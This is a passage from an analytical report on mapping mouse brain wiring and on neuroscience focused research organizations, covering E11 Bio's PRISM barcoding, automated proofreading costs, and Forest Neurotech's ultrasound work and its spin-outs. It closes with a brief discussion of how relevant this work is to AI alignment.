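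### What automated proofreading changes

These estimates assume roughly the software of 2023. In May 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, which divides the images into fragments of neurons and tries different ways of joining them. A neural network trained on thousands of verified neurons scores each combination, and those that don't look like a real cell are rejected. In a test on mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors in axons as the previous best method.

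Schons reports that PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading time about 80-fold, letting a person proofread 67,200 cubic micrometers of tissue per hour. At that pace, proofreading a 500-cubic-millimeter mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 working years. This is about 27 times less than Wellcome's estimate, so the 80-fold reduction must be measured from a higher baseline than Wellcome's.

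A later result from Google gives nearly the same total. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, describe a program called MoGen that learned the shapes of 1,795 mouse axons and then generated millions of artificial ones. Experts could not tell its fragments from real ones. When these made up 10% of PATHFINDER's training data, its errors fell by a further 4.4%, mostly because it made fewer merges. They say this would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the number of errors, the total would be about 3,600 person-years. Both totals come from the same research group, so this is not independent confirmation.

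After this change, proofreading would take 3,700 person-years and cost about $260–780 million, since Wellcome's figures imply $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. With the older estimates for imaging, alignment and segmentation, the whole map would cost $1.3–1.9 billion. Alignment and segmentation would now be the largest expense, and even with perfect proofreading software the map would cost at least $1 billion. Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost only a few hundred million dollars once proofreading is essentially automatic, but this requires the other steps to become much cheaper too. That seems possible for segmentation, where Payne expects more efficient software to cut costs 10- to 100-fold.

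Other teams are automating the same work in different ways. *Autoproof* (2025) presents a system that learns from corrections people have already made to fly brain reconstructions. Its developers tested it during actual proofreading, adding its merges directly to the reconstruction, because a separate benchmark might not contain the same mix of errors. Newer models match experts at repairing split errors and recognizing merge errors, but a merge error still has to be corrected after it is recognized. People still do much of the work, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports that even a fruit fly brain takes years of human effort to verify and annotate.

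Thomas Macrina founded Zetta AI after working on the cubic millimeter as a graduate student. The company sells image alignment, neuron tracing and proofreading to research groups, according to Princeton University (2025). Sebastian Seung's Princeton laboratory began using neural networks on electron microscope images in 2007, but it has since closed its image-analysis effort and left the mouse brain to Zetta, according to Seung Lab's *Welcome to the Connectomic Era*. Macrina writes in *AI for Whole Brain Circuit Mapping* that the mouse is a 1,000-fold increase in scale and will require substantial improvements in accuracy and cost.

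Zetta aims to produce a complete map of the mouse brain by 2034. Wellcome estimated in its 2023 study that this would take 10 to 15 years, which means finishing between 2033 and 2038. Zetta's target is early in that range but still within it, even though the company specializes in automating the slowest step. Zetta can meet the target only if others stain, cut and image a brain in time.

### Which costs coordination can remove

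An organization with enough money can speed up imaging by buying faster microscopes, running them day and night, and keeping trained operators on staff. Wellcome expects only a handful of centers worldwide to image whole mouse brains, while many more groups could share the later software work. Zanichelli and colleagues also think mapping a mouse brain will probably need a large central facility.

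Coordination would also help laboratories agree on data formats, so that they could share one copy of the images and use every proofreader's corrections to train the next version of the software. *Autoproof* and PATHFINDER both depend on earlier human work of this kind. These savings are modest compared with the cost of proofreading. With 1,000 full-time proofreaders, a perfectly managed project would take a century at Wellcome's rate and less than four years at PATHFINDER's, and almost all of that difference comes from better software.

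Staining a whole brain evenly and cutting it without a serious gap also require technical advances, though a well-run team can make more attempts and learn faster from failures. E11 Bio hopes to avoid part of the problem by using protein barcodes and expansion microscopy.

The largest improvement in proofreading so far came from a technology company and its academic partners. If an FRO had been founded in 2023 to make proofreading cheaper, its problem would have shrunk about 27-fold by Wellcome's measure, regardless of the FRO's own work. The AI industry has no similar reason to learn how to stain and slice a mouse brain, so an FRO would probably save more time on those steps.

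## E11 Bio and the PRISM method

E11 Bio is trying to make brain mapping cheaper by labeling neurons before imaging them. Its method is called PRISM, short for Protein-barcode Reconstruction via Iterative Staining with Molecular annotations. According to Convergent Research's *E11 Bio*, the organization was founded in 2021 in Alameda, California, and its donors include Eric and Wendy Schmidt, James Fickel, and the Hearst and Bechtel foundations.

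In a grayscale image, segmentation software can use only shape and texture. It would make fewer mistakes if each neuron carried a distinctive label along its whole length. Brainbow, a technique from 2007, gave neurons random mixtures of four fluorescent colors, which produced about 100 distinguishable hues. Strands of RNA can provide far more labels, but they aren't abundant enough throughout a cell to show its shape. PRISM uses proteins, which fill the cell, and distinguishes most of them with antibodies instead of by color.

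### From virus to traced neuron

*Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, a preprint posted by Park, Sheridan and colleagues in September 2025, describes a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus. E11 carried out the study with academic laboratories. E11 led the development of the method and analyzed the images, while Sam Rodriques's group at the Francis Crick Institute in London led the imaging.

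The team started with 18 protein tags, each a chain of 6 to 19 amino acids, and attached each tag to green fluorescent protein (GFP), which spreads throughout a neuron. They mixed equal amounts of DNA for the 18 tagged proteins and packaged the mixture into a single batch of viruses that don't cause disease, each carrying the gene for one tagged protein. They injected a quarter of a microliter of the batch into the hippocampus. Several viruses infect each neuron by chance, so one neuron might make tags 2, 5 and 11 while its neighbor makes tags 5, 9, 14 and 17. Each neuron's combination of tags is its protein barcode.

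At least three weeks later, technicians cut the brain into slices 50 micrometers thick, embedded them in gel and swelled them about fivefold in each direction. Each point in the image then covered about 35 by 35 by 80 nanometers of the original tissue, fine enough to show axons and synapses.

A light microscope can separate only a few colors at once, so the team read the tags in rounds. They applied dyed antibodies that stick to a few of the tags, took pictures, washed the antibodies off with a hot detergent solution and started again with different ones. After eight washes and 12 rounds of imaging, they had 23 channels, one for each of the 18 tags and five for proteins found at synapses. They stained one tag in every round so they could line up the images. Each wash typically removed more than 93% of the signal, so little carried over into the next round.

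The software uses the barcodes twice. During segmentation, one neural network cleans up the signal by estimating the average brightness of each tag across a whole cell. Another uses shape to predict whether neighboring points belong to the same neuron. The software combines this prediction with a direct comparison of the points' barcodes, so touching axons with different barcodes tend to stay separate.

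The second use is automatic proofreading. The software calculates an average barcode for each fragment and joins fragments whose barcodes are similar and whose ends are within about 10 micrometers of each other. The team set the first step to make more splits and fewer merges, because a fragment that wrongly combines two neurons has a mixture of their barcodes and is hard to match.

### How many neurons 18 tags can distinguish

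A neuron either has a given tag or lacks it, so each additional tag doubles the number of possible codes. Two tags allow four codes, and 18 allow 2^18 = 262,144. One of these codes has no tags, so a neuron with that code looks the same as an unlabeled cell.

Far fewer codes are useful in practice, partly because some occur more often than others. In the pilot, a labeled cell had four tags on average, and there are only 3,060 ways to choose four tags from 18. Most cells had three to six, which allows about 31,000 codes, or 12% of the total. Cells also start to share codes by chance long before the codes run out, just as two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday.

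Of the 146 labeled cell bodies in the pilot, 120 had a code that no other cell shared. Most of the other 26 had only a single tag. In simulations of larger populations with the same mixture of tags, Park and colleagues could label only about 5,150 cells before half of them shared a code with another.

E11's much larger figure of 100,000 codes comes from a simulation of a million labeled cells, an average of ten cells per code. E11 calls this a 750-fold improvement on earlier multicolor methods, which is correct for the number of different codes that appear. A better measure of how well barcodes identify neurons is the number of cells that can be labeled with half of them still unique. That number rose 64-fold, from about 80 cells to 5,150.

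Sharing a code matters less when two cells are far apart, because the software mostly compares nearby fragments. But a whole mouse brain has 70 million neurons, and their axons can run for many millimeters among those of other cells. Park and colleagues suggest that 30 tags could give every cell in the mouse brain its own barcode. Thirty tags allow about 1.07 billion codes, and if all were equally likely, about 94% of the 70 million neurons would have a unique one. If each tag instead appeared independently in 22% of cells, as in the pilot, a typical neuron would share its code with roughly 6 to 20 others. So E11 needs to add more tags and deliver them more evenly.

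### What the pilot achieved

The pilot covers about 0.01 cubic millimeters, a hundredth of the mouse cortex sample that the MICrONS program mapped. The team tested the software using 1,542 hand-traced neurons and neuron fragments with a combined length of 232 millimeters. They compared the full method with simpler versions, starting with a single-color image of GFP.

| What the segmentation software used | Average error-free distance (micrometers) | Corrections still needed |
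|---|---|---|
| GFP only | 5.4 | 1,466 |
| 18 tags, uncleaned | 10.4 | 1,117 |
| 18 tags, cleaned up | 14.7 | 636 |
| 18 tags, cleaned up, with direct barcode comparison | 21.3 | 690 |

Barcodes made the error-free distance about four times as long and roughly halved the number of corrections, though the corrections were counted in a slightly smaller region than the one used to measure distance. Direct comparison slightly increased the number of corrections because it causes more splits, but it also reduced merges, which the automatic proofreader has more trouble fixing.

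E11's best-known result is an eightfold increase in error-free distance, which includes automatic proofreading. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, attribute it to a fourfold gain from better segmentation multiplied by a further gain from proofreading, which was two- to fourfold across their accuracy measures. In the preprint's test on a smaller region, proofreading raised the normalized error-free distance from 0.446 to 0.610, a factor of 1.4. Multiplying the two gains in distance gives about 5.4. The eightfold figure may come from a direct comparison with GFP in the smaller region, but the published numbers don't make this clear.

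Even an eightfold gain over GFP would mean only about 43 micrometers between errors. In the electron microscope data from mouse hippocampus, software followed axons for 108 micrometers on average. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the PRISM test includes dendrites and the region is so small that perfect tracing would have scored only about 118 micrometers. Still, PRISM has so far outperformed single-color light microscopy, which is much easier to beat than the best electron microscope software.

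The test was also favorable in other ways. The team chose a region with relatively few alignment faults, and accuracy was substantially lower outside it. The hand-traced paths followed the main branches and left out small spines, the protrusions on dendrites where many synapses form. For the proofreading test, the team picked an area with many hand-traced neurons and obvious splits. That is a sensible way to test whether barcodes can repair splits, but it probably exaggerates the average benefit.

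PRISM also traces only neurons that the viruses have labeled. In the pilot, 152 of the 298 cell bodies had no tag, leaving 49% labeled. If labeling is random, both neurons will be labeled at only about 24% of connections. The true share in the pilot is probably lower, since many axons come from cells outside the injected area. Partial labeling is acceptable for studying the shape of individual neurons, but a connectome needs nearly all neurons.

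The synapse results are more impressive. The software looked for places where a protein from the sending side of a synapse overlapped one from the receiving side, and found about 9 million. Compared with human annotations, it scored 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and false detections. Assigning synapses to the right neuron was harder, with a score of 0.85.

The team also used these labels to study thorny excrescences, large clumps of synapses on the dendrites of some hippocampal neurons. They examined 247 and found that those close together on the same dendrite tended to be similar in size. Electron microscopes can show these structures in detail but can't directly identify the proteins in them, so PRISM was well suited to this discovery. But the hippocampus is one of the brain's learning circuits, and E11 has not released comparable data from the hypothalamus or brainstem,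 which matter most for the alignment argument.

### Reconnecting neurons across gaps

Software can also use barcodes to help rejoin an axon across lost tissue, by looking for the same code on both sides of the gap. Park and colleagues repaired small real gaps this way. To test larger gaps, they compared separate parts of the volume as if the tissue between them were missing.

With all 18 tags, matches across 75 micrometers scored 0.84 on the same scale as the synapse tests, compared with 0.23 with only three tags. At 200 micrometers, matches using all 18 tags scored only 0.46, and about a third of the proposed matches were wrong. The preprint's statement that PRISM reconnects neurons "across discontinuities spanning hundreds of microns" is true of some neurons, but too many matches were wrong at that distance for a reliable map. The test also assumed perfect segmentation on both sides of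 the gap.

Most gaps in a carefully cut brain would be much shorter, like the 225-nanometer one in the electron microscope data from the hippocampus. PRISM also needs far fewer cuts. A brain one centimeter long would make 200 slices at the pilot's thickness, compared with 250,000 for electron microscopy. The software would still have to match tens of thousands of fibers at each cut surface. The pilot volume would fit inside one slice. E11 has shown that barcodes can be used to match neurons across gaps, but it has not yet published a map of neurons traced through a long series of real slices.

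### LICONN and tracing every neuron

LICONN, short for light-microscopy-based connectomics, is a different approach that combines tissue expansion, staining for protein density and deep-learning segmentation, according to preLights, a site where scientists discuss new preprints. The stain colors proteins throughout the tissue, so it shows every cell, labeled or not, in an image that resembles an electron micrograph. LICONN's developers can therefore trace tissue densely, including synapses, and still add antibodies that identify particular molecules.

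| | PRISM pilot | LICONN | Electron microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons it can trace | those with barcodes | all in the sample | all in the sample |
| How software separates them | shape and barcode | shape | shape |
| Direct molecular labels | yes | yes | mostly lost |
| Crossing a gap | match barcodes | match shapes | match shapes |

LICONN shows that a light microscope can do dense connectomics, a central assumption of E11's plan. But it doesn't give each cell its own identity label, so its software has to follow continuous fibers, much as it would in electron microscope images, and is vulnerable to the same gaps. Advances in shape-based software such as PATHFINDER can help LICONN directly, and Michał Januszewski worked on both.

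LICONN and PRISM should complement each other. A dense stain could provide the outline of every cell, while barcodes could help show which fragments belong to the same cell when a join is doubtful or there is a gap. Julia Lyudchik, a developer of LICONN, also worked on PRISM at E11. Payne mentioned combining the two methods in the December 2024 roadmap, and in October 2025 he and his colleagues still listed this kind of combination as a next step that would extend self-correcting tracing to connectomics. On its own, PRISM is best thought of as an improved way to trace selected neurons.

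Tracing every fiber would probably require more expansion, which makes imaging more expensive. Swelling the tissue tenfold in each direction instead of fivefold would give the gel eight times the volume, and technicians would have to stain and image all of it in every round. The barcodes would also have to reach nearly every neuron in the brain. A virus that crosses from the blood into the brain could spread them more widely than a local injection, but the pilot tested only injection into one region.

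### What other laboratories can use

E11 has released most of what another group would need to try PRISM. Addgene, a nonprofit that distributes DNA to laboratories, lists two sets of 18 plasmids in its *E11 Bio PRISM Collection*. Researchers use these small rings of DNA to make the viruses. One set is for the tags in the pilot, and the other lets researchers restrict the barcodes to particular types of neurons. This could be especially useful in the hypothalamus, where someone studying a drive might want to trace a few cell types long before a whole-brain map exists.

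The raw images, segmentations, training data and manual annotations are free to download through Amazon Web Services. E11 has also published its code for training the neural networks, as well as Volara, a software package that splits very large images into blocks and processes them on many computers. Volara came out in May 2025, before the preprint, and is also useful for other kinds of microscopy.

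PRISM's licensing terms are fairly open. E11 Bio's *PRISM Technology* lists the data and Volara under a license that permits commercial use as long as people share their adaptations on the same terms. The plasmids are available only for noncommercial work, and E11 has applied for a patent related to the method. These terms suit academic neuroscience, but a company would need a separate agreement to use the full method.

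There is little evidence yet that anyone outside E11 has used PRISM. Neither E11 nor Addgene's page names an independent laboratory that has produced a PRISM dataset. In October 2025, E11 was inviting early adopters to become development partners, and the next month it presented posters at the Society for Neuroscience meeting. A laboratory that ordered the plasmids then would have needed time to make viruses, inject mice, complete many rounds of staining and write up the results, so a lack of published studies after one year isn't surprising. If there were still none after another year or two, that would be a worse sign, because Convergent wants its FROs to change how a field works.

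### Two years into the roadmap

In December 2024, Payne predicted a mouse connectome within five years. Payne also expected E11 to publish a preprint in early 2025 and then periodically release larger datasets, with both tissue volume and the number of barcodes increasing roughly tenfold each year.

| December 2024 plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| preprint in early 2025 | posted on September 28, 2025 |
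| methods that other laboratories can use | released with the preprint |
| about ten times more tissue each year | no sign of a public dataset larger than the pilot |
| about ten times more barcodes each year | 18 tags in the latest published work, as in 2024 |
| mouse connectome by December 2029 | three years left |
| at least 100-fold lower cost | untested on a large volume |

The preprint's delay of about six months is minor, but the lack of growth since then is more serious. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimeters is 50,000 times larger than the pilot, so E11 would need about 4.7 tenfold increases in volume to reach that size. The roadmap already included a preview of the pilot, so the count starts in December 2024. At one tenfold increase a year, E11 would reach a whole mouse brain in about August 2029, which left a margin of roughly four months.

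On this schedule, E11 would have mapped 0.1 cubic millimeters by December 2025 and a full cubic millimeter by December 2026. It appears to have published neither. In May 2026, the newest entry on its blog page (*Latest Blog*) was from October 2025, and in July its home page (*Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience*) still showcased the pilot. E11 may well have larger unreleased datasets, and growth could come in jumps as it builds better microscopes. But if the pilot is still its largest volume, the volume it maps would have to grow about 37-fold a year for three years to meet the target. If E11 resumed tenfold yearly growth now, it would reach a whole mouse brain around August 2031.

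The number of barcodes is also behind schedule, judging by what has been made public. A tenfold increase in possible codes takes about 3.3 more tags, so two years of growth would have brought the number of tags to about 25. Finding a suitable tag takes some work, because it must survive expansion, spread through the neuron and bind an antibody that binds none of the other tags.

Microscopes are probably a larger obstacle. The pilot used a confocal microscope, a common laboratory instrument, but the roadmap depends on light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin plane of tissue and photograph it all at once. In February 2026, more than a year into a five-year plan, E11 Bio was still advertising for someone to design, build and maintain these systems for imaging at the scale of a whole mouse brain (*Scientist, Light Sheet Microscopy*, 2026).

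The schedule also conflicts with the usual life of an FRO. The upper limit for Convergent's first FROs was seven years, so E11, founded in 2021, would end in 2028, before the connectome is due. Payne wrote in late 2024 that E11 had assembled its team over the previous two years, and counting from late 2022 would give it until about the end of 2029. Either way, the roadmap leaves little time for delays unless E11 gets an extension or hands the work to a partner.

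### The 100-fold cost claim

E11 expected to reduce the cost of a mouse connectome at least 100-fold, and Balwit reports its target as $100 million. These figures are consistent, since the older estimates for electron microscopy add up to roughly $8–22 billion, and 1% of that is $80–220 million. Payne suggested that later brains might cost tens of millions of dollars each, or perhaps as little as $10 million, once someone had paid for the microscopes and development.

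The roadmap divides the saving among imaging, segmentation and proofreading. Light-sheet microscopes would cut imaging costs by 90%, to $20–30 million, and more efficient software would cut segmentation costs by a factor of 10 to 100, to $8–80 million. Proofreading would therefore have to cost no more than tens of millions of dollars. At $50 million, it would be 140 to 420 times cheaper than Wellcome's estimate.

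The pilot gives some support to the segmentation estimate. Its four neural networks took about five hours on 175 graphics processors, or about 875 processor-hours. Scaled up 50,000-fold, that is about 44 million processor-hours, which would cost about $44 million at an illustrative price of $1 per processor-hour. This is within the range that Payne's figures imply. The calculation leaves out aligning the images and joining the segments, and it assumes that the method would not need more tags or greater expansion.

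The imaging estimate is harder to assess. Electron microscopes image each section once, but the pilot needed 12 rounds of imaging. A microscope that costs a tenth as much per pass would save nothing if it needed 12 passes. E11 can offset this by reading more tags at once or using faster cameras. Payne may already have allowed for the extra passes, but the roadmap doesn't include the calculation.

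Since 2024, PATHFINDER has probably reduced the cost of proofreading for electron microscope images to about $260–780 million, and the cost of the whole map to about $1.3–1.9 billion. A $100 million connectome would now be 13 to 19 times cheaper than a map made from those images, rather than 100 times cheaper. Payne and colleagues still repeated the 100-fold figure in October 2025, this time without a date.

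E11 would need a further 5- to 16-fold improvement to bring the cost of proofreading from PATHFINDER's level down to $50 million. An eightfold gain from barcodes would fall within that range. But E11 measured its gain against software that used a single color, and PATHFINDER may already correct many of the same mistakes by recognizing the shapes of neurons. A useful test would be to run the best shape-based software on densely stained tissue, with and without barcodes, and count the human corrections still needed. E11 has proposed combining its barcodes with methods like PATHFINDER but has not published such a comparison.

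Even at $100 million, one mouse connectome would cost twice the upper end of Convergent's usual budget for an entire FRO. Payne's roadmap therefore included a request for partners with microscopes, computing power and storage. Payne also co-wrote IFP's proposal for five publicly funded brain maps, which would be another way to pay for the work. E11 could succeed as an FRO by giving such partners a reliable method, even if it never maps a whole brain itself. The pilot is good evidence that barcodes improve tracing in a small piece of tissue, but before committing to a whole-brain project built around PRISM, a funder would want to see it work on at least a cubic millimeter, with nearly every neuron labeled.

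## Forest Neurotech and other brain-related focused research organizations

Forest Neurotech, Convergent's other neuroscience FRO, builds ultrasound devices to read and influence activity in living brains, whereas E11 maps the wiring of dead ones. Sumner Norman, Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman founded Forest in California in 2023 to develop a brain-computer interface, a device that lets a computer read from the brain or act on it. Most well-known interfaces use electrodes that surgeons place in brain tissue. These reach a few millimeters deep at most and record only nearby neurons. Ultrasound can travel through many centimeters of soft tissue without anything being inserted into it.

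### Reading brain activity from blood

Functional ultrasound tracks brain activity through blood flow rather than the electrical signals of neurons. When neurons become more active, nearby vessels deliver more blood. The device sends sound waves into the brain, red blood cells scatter some of the sound back, and software turns the echoes into maps of blood flow and volume. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by a company developing the technology, compares this with functional MRI, which relies on the same connection between neurons and blood but needs a machine too big to wear.

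A review by Zhang (2026), *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, gives the resolution of functional ultrasound as about 100 micrometers. At the density of the mouse cortex that MICrONS mapped, a cube that wide contains about 120 neurons, so each point in the image shows their combined activity. The device can take a new image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but blood flow responds slowly, which limits the effective time resolution to one or two seconds, while a nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond. Functional ultrasound can therefore show that a region has become more active, but not which neuron fired first or which neurons connect to each other.

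Functional ultrasound is good enough for some purposes. Caltech researchers used it to predict where an animal intended to move a cursor, among eight targets evenly spaced in a circle. Their average error was less than 40 degrees. Random guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees, so the signal carried information about the animal's intention, although neighboring targets are only 45 degrees apart. The system also worked without the daily recalibration that other interfaces need.

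The main practical obstacle is the skull, because bone absorbs and distorts ultrasound. Researchers have mostly worked around this by studying people who are missing a piece of skull or have an artificial replacement. In June 2026 Aleph published a three-dimensional image of the vessels in a living person's brain, taken through an intact skull using microbubbles, tiny bubbles in the bloodstream that reflect sound strongly. Aleph also released the data and software. The image shows where the vessels are, but reading brain activity requires detecting small changes in how much blood they hold, which is harder.

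### Stimulating the brain with focused ultrasound

Ultrasound focused on one spot can also change brain activity. The skull interferes with this less than with imaging, because the sound crosses it only once and can be sent at lower frequencies, which pass through bone more easily.

University of Arizona researchers treated 20 people for depression, giving each 11 ten-minute sessions of focused ultrasound. Medical Device Developments reports that 45–60% had substantially milder symptoms afterward and that seven (35%) went into remission. People with depression often improve after sham treatment too, so this result justifies a controlled trial but isn't strong evidence that the therapy works. Grey Matter Neurosciences, a company in Toronto, expects to start a small randomized trial in early 2027. Its helmet has more than 2,000 transmitters and can reach surface and deep brain structures, according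 to Curing with Sound's *Focused Ultrasound for Depression and Beyond with Grey Matter Neurosciences*.

Forest wants one device to both stimulate the brain and measure its response, so that it could adjust the stimulation. Zhang describes such systems as still at the proof-of-concept stage. The safety of long-term exposure to ultrasound is also unclear, and decoding is not yet reliable in brains affected by disease.

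### Forest 1 and its British trial

Convergent Research announced Forest's largest publicly known donation, $14 million from Eric Schmidt, in March 2024. By then Forest had signed a five-year agreement with Butterfly Network, which makes chip-based ultrasound devices. Forest agreed to pay $20 million for licenses, chips, services and development milestones, according to NeuroNews' *Butterfly Network and Forest Neurotech to partner on development of next-generation BCIs*. An entire FRO usually costs $20–50 million, so this was a very large commitment to one supplier.

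The chip helped Forest shrink an ultrasound machine into Forest 1, a small device that rests on the scalp. Forest eventually plans to make it small enough to implant in the skull, directly on the surface of the brain. Core Memory, a technology publication, reports that Forest has presented results showing that its ultrasound picks up signals from much deeper in the brain than electrodes do. Depth is a basic advantage of ultrasound, so a more demanding test is how much researchers can infer about a person's mental state from Forest 1's data.

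In January 2025 ARIA (2025) announced £6.5 million in funding for a partnership between Forest, the University of Plymouth and a group of public hospitals in and around east London. The Health Research Authority's *Forest-1* describes an exploratory trial at a single site, with up to 30 patients who are not expected to benefit medically. The researchers want to model three "brain states" (mood, attention and reinforcement learning) and find out whether the device is safe and tolerable. An ethics committee approved the study in December 2025.

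The first participants began taking part in 2026. One had survived a motorbike accident and another a brain abscess, according to Barking, Havering and Redbridge University Hospitals NHS Trust's *Head injury survivors help us understand the brain*. In each session, researchers place the device where skull bone is missing or has been replaced. Participants then rate words as positive or negative while ignoring happy or sad faces beside the words, or watch short videos chosen to make them feel happy or sad.

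By July 2026 the team had recruited 18 of a planned 20 people, and seven had finished all their visits, according to the same hospitals' *Brain injury survivors reflect on our groundbreaking trial*. The University of Plymouth originally gave a target of 30. The team has not reported any results. The sessions that the hospitals describe involve only imaging, although the study plan also includes stimulation. So it is not yet known whether Forest 1 can distinguish a happy state from a sad one or change one into the other.

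Even a positive result would be hard to generalize. All the participants have had major skull surgery, many after a brain injury. The location of the opening depends on the surgery each person needed, so researchers will get a good view of different regions in different participants. With only 20 people, it may be hard to separate differences between emotions from differences between patients. The project has funding for three and a half years, so the full results might not appear until 2028 or later.

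### The move to Merge Labs

On January 15, 2026, a new company, Merge Labs, announced that it had raised $252 million. Its investors include OpenAI, Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video-game company Valve. Norman and Aflalo are two of its six co-founders. The others are the Caltech professor Mikhail Shapiro and three technology entrepreneurs, Alex Blania, Sandro Herbig and Sam Altman. Altman also runs OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes his role at Merge as personal.

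Accounts of Merge's origins differ. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it began as an internal project at Forest. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, which draws on interviews with all the founders except Altman, reports that Norman started thinking about a company while at Forest and that the article's author introduced him to Altman around September 2024. Altman, Blania and Herbig had meanwhile been meeting scientists and had concluded that existing interfaces were inadequate. Much of Merge's early technology comes from Shapiro's laboratory.

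If Merge grew out of a project inside Forest, Forest's donors paid for some of the company's early development. If it grew mainly out of Shapiro's research, Forest lost two leaders but perhaps not much technology.

Merge plans to go beyond Forest 1 by adding proteins to neurons. The proteins would report the cells' activity in a form that ultrasound can detect, so the device would no longer depend entirely on signals from blood. They would probably be delivered by gene therapy. Core Memory notes that no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. (E11's barcodes face a similar problem in mice.) *Nature* reported that the technology will take decades to develop, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*. TechInformed quotes Merge's own plan to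 "think in decades rather than years" and found no timeline for clinical trials in the company's launch note.

Forest's third founder, Biederman, has since started a company too. Bridge Neurotech, launched in October 2026, is developing a wearable device to read the brain through the skull. *WIRED* first reported the launch and presented Bridge as a rival to Merge. According to *'The pieces are finally in place'* (Constantin, 2026), Biederman led the work on miniaturized imaging at Forest, and Bridge will license Butterfly's chips, as Forest did.

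| | Forest Neurotech | Merge Labs | Bridge Neurotech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | nonprofit FRO | company | company |
| Announced money | $14 million from Schmidt, plus other donations; £6.5 million for the British trial | $252 million | $13.5 million |
| Forest founders | all three originally | Norman and Aflalo | Biederman |
| Device | on the scalp now, an implant later | ultrasound plus proteins, at first perhaps resting on the brain's outer membrane | wearable |
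| Tests in people | 18 recruited by July 2026 | no published timeline | enrolling healthy adults and people with certain skull implants |

Forest kept its British trial, which continued to recruit after Merge's launch and still uses Forest 1, but it is less clear what else Forest kept. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Core Memory's article mentions whether Merge licensed anything from Forest, whether Forest owns shares in Merge, or who succeeded Norman as chief executive. There is little public evidence of what Forest has done since January apart from the trial.

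### Success for the FRO or loss for the public

Supporters of FROs can reasonably count this as a success, especially if Forest's donors wanted to attract large investments in ultrasound interfaces. Convergent accepts a company as one way for an FRO to end, and Forest planned for a commercial product early on. In its 2023 agreement with Butterfly, it promised Butterfly extra revenue for every unit sold. Three years later, investors had put $265.5 million into two companies started by Forest's founders, more than five times the upper end of the usual FRO budget.

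But Convergent also promised in 2024 that Forest would share its tools, research and discoveries with other scientists. Norman had made a similar case in a seminar. The summary in the Foresight Institute's *Neurotech for Mental Health* describes FROs as a way to do coordinated engineering that benefits society broadly. Norman and Aflalo joined Merge before the British trial had produced any results, and the people who know most about Forest's technology now have investors who expect a return. The companies may publish a lot, but they have no obligation to give away a device that would help their competitors.

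It is also possible that investors would have come anyway. Core Memory reports that Altman had talked about a new kind of external interface for at least three years before Merge's launch, since about when Forest was starting. Butterfly Network announced that Aleph also uses its chips, through a program it offers to outside companies. If private interest was already this strong, Forest may have sped the field up only slightly. But Forest was an early customer for these chips in brain imaging, and its payments may have made them more useful to the companies that followed.

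Investment is weak evidence that the technology works. Merge's investors are betting largely on proteins that nobody can yet deliver throughout a human brain, and Bridge's are betting on reading activity through bone. Forest 1 doesn't use these proteins or read through bone. A successful trial would show that a small ultrasound device can read something useful about emotion through an opening in the skull, which would be valuable but far less than the companies have promised.

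The contracts would help settle whether donors got good value. If Forest received shares or royalties and spends them on open research, the spin-out could fund more public work than the donations did. But if Merge got Forest's inventions for little or nothing, donors subsidized a company that could have afforded to pay. The companies' patents would show how much they rely on Forest's work.

What happens to the trial data and the Forest 1 device matters even more. Forest will have kept its promise if it publishes the data and other hospitals can get the device on reasonable terms, whoever employs its founders. If the results appear only in summary and the device is never available outside the partnership, the public will have gained little that a company would not have provided. The departure of all three founders is certain, but Forest has not yet delivered most of the public benefit it promised.

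### Meridial and CHI-FRO

Convergent Research and ARIA launched Meridial in April 2026, as one of the first two FROs to come out of their British residency for founders (Convergent Research, 2026). Meridial aims to build infrastructure for mapping connectivity in living brains. If it could do this at the level of single cells, researchers might observe a circuit working and trace its wiring in the same animal, which would address one of the main weaknesses of maps made after death. Meridial has not yet published a map or method.

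CHI-FRO aims to produce standard models of the human mind as programs that different laboratories could run and test against the same human behavior. Psychologists have many models of memory, attention and choice, but most cover one kind of task and are hard to combine. A shared model would let researchers see whether an improvement in one area makes predictions worse in another. CHI-FRO is still a plan and has no model that outsiders can run.

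### How close this work is to alignment

Forest's connection to alignment is weak but real. Ultrasound reaches much deeper than electrodes, so researchers could use it to observe steering circuits at work in people. One of the three states in the British trial is reinforcement learning, so the researchers may learn which regions respond when a person receives a reward. Unlike mice, participants can also tell the researchers what they feel.

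Functional ultrasound's resolution is a serious limitation, however. In one part of the hypothalamus, neurons that promote hunger are mixed in with neurons that suppress it. A blood signal averaged over a hundred or so cells would show activity there, but not which type of neuron was responsible. The technique could help test whether a region identified from a mouse connectome has a similar function in people, but it can't show how the circuit produces a drive.

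OpenAI, one of Merge's supporters, says that brain interfaces would give people a more direct way to express what they want, and Blania considers such a device as important as artificial general intelligence. A better interface might make instructions to an AI system clearer, but the system can understand exactly what someone wants and still pursue something else. According to the Foresight Institute's *Sumner Norman*, Norman gave a talk in 2023 on what brain interfaces could contribute to whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behavior. Recordings from a living brain could help check such a simulation, though blood signals would test it only coarsely.

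CHI-FRO's subject is closer to alignment than Forest's, because a good model of human judgment could help developers predict how people would react to an AI system's plans. Such a model could also be built without a connectome. But a program can predict that people will help a stranger without containing anything like the mechanism that makes them care, and the case for studying steering circuits depends on finding that mechanism. Of the FROs discussed here, only E11's main product would directly supply the wiring diagrams this case requires.

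## The NIH BRAIN CONNECTS program

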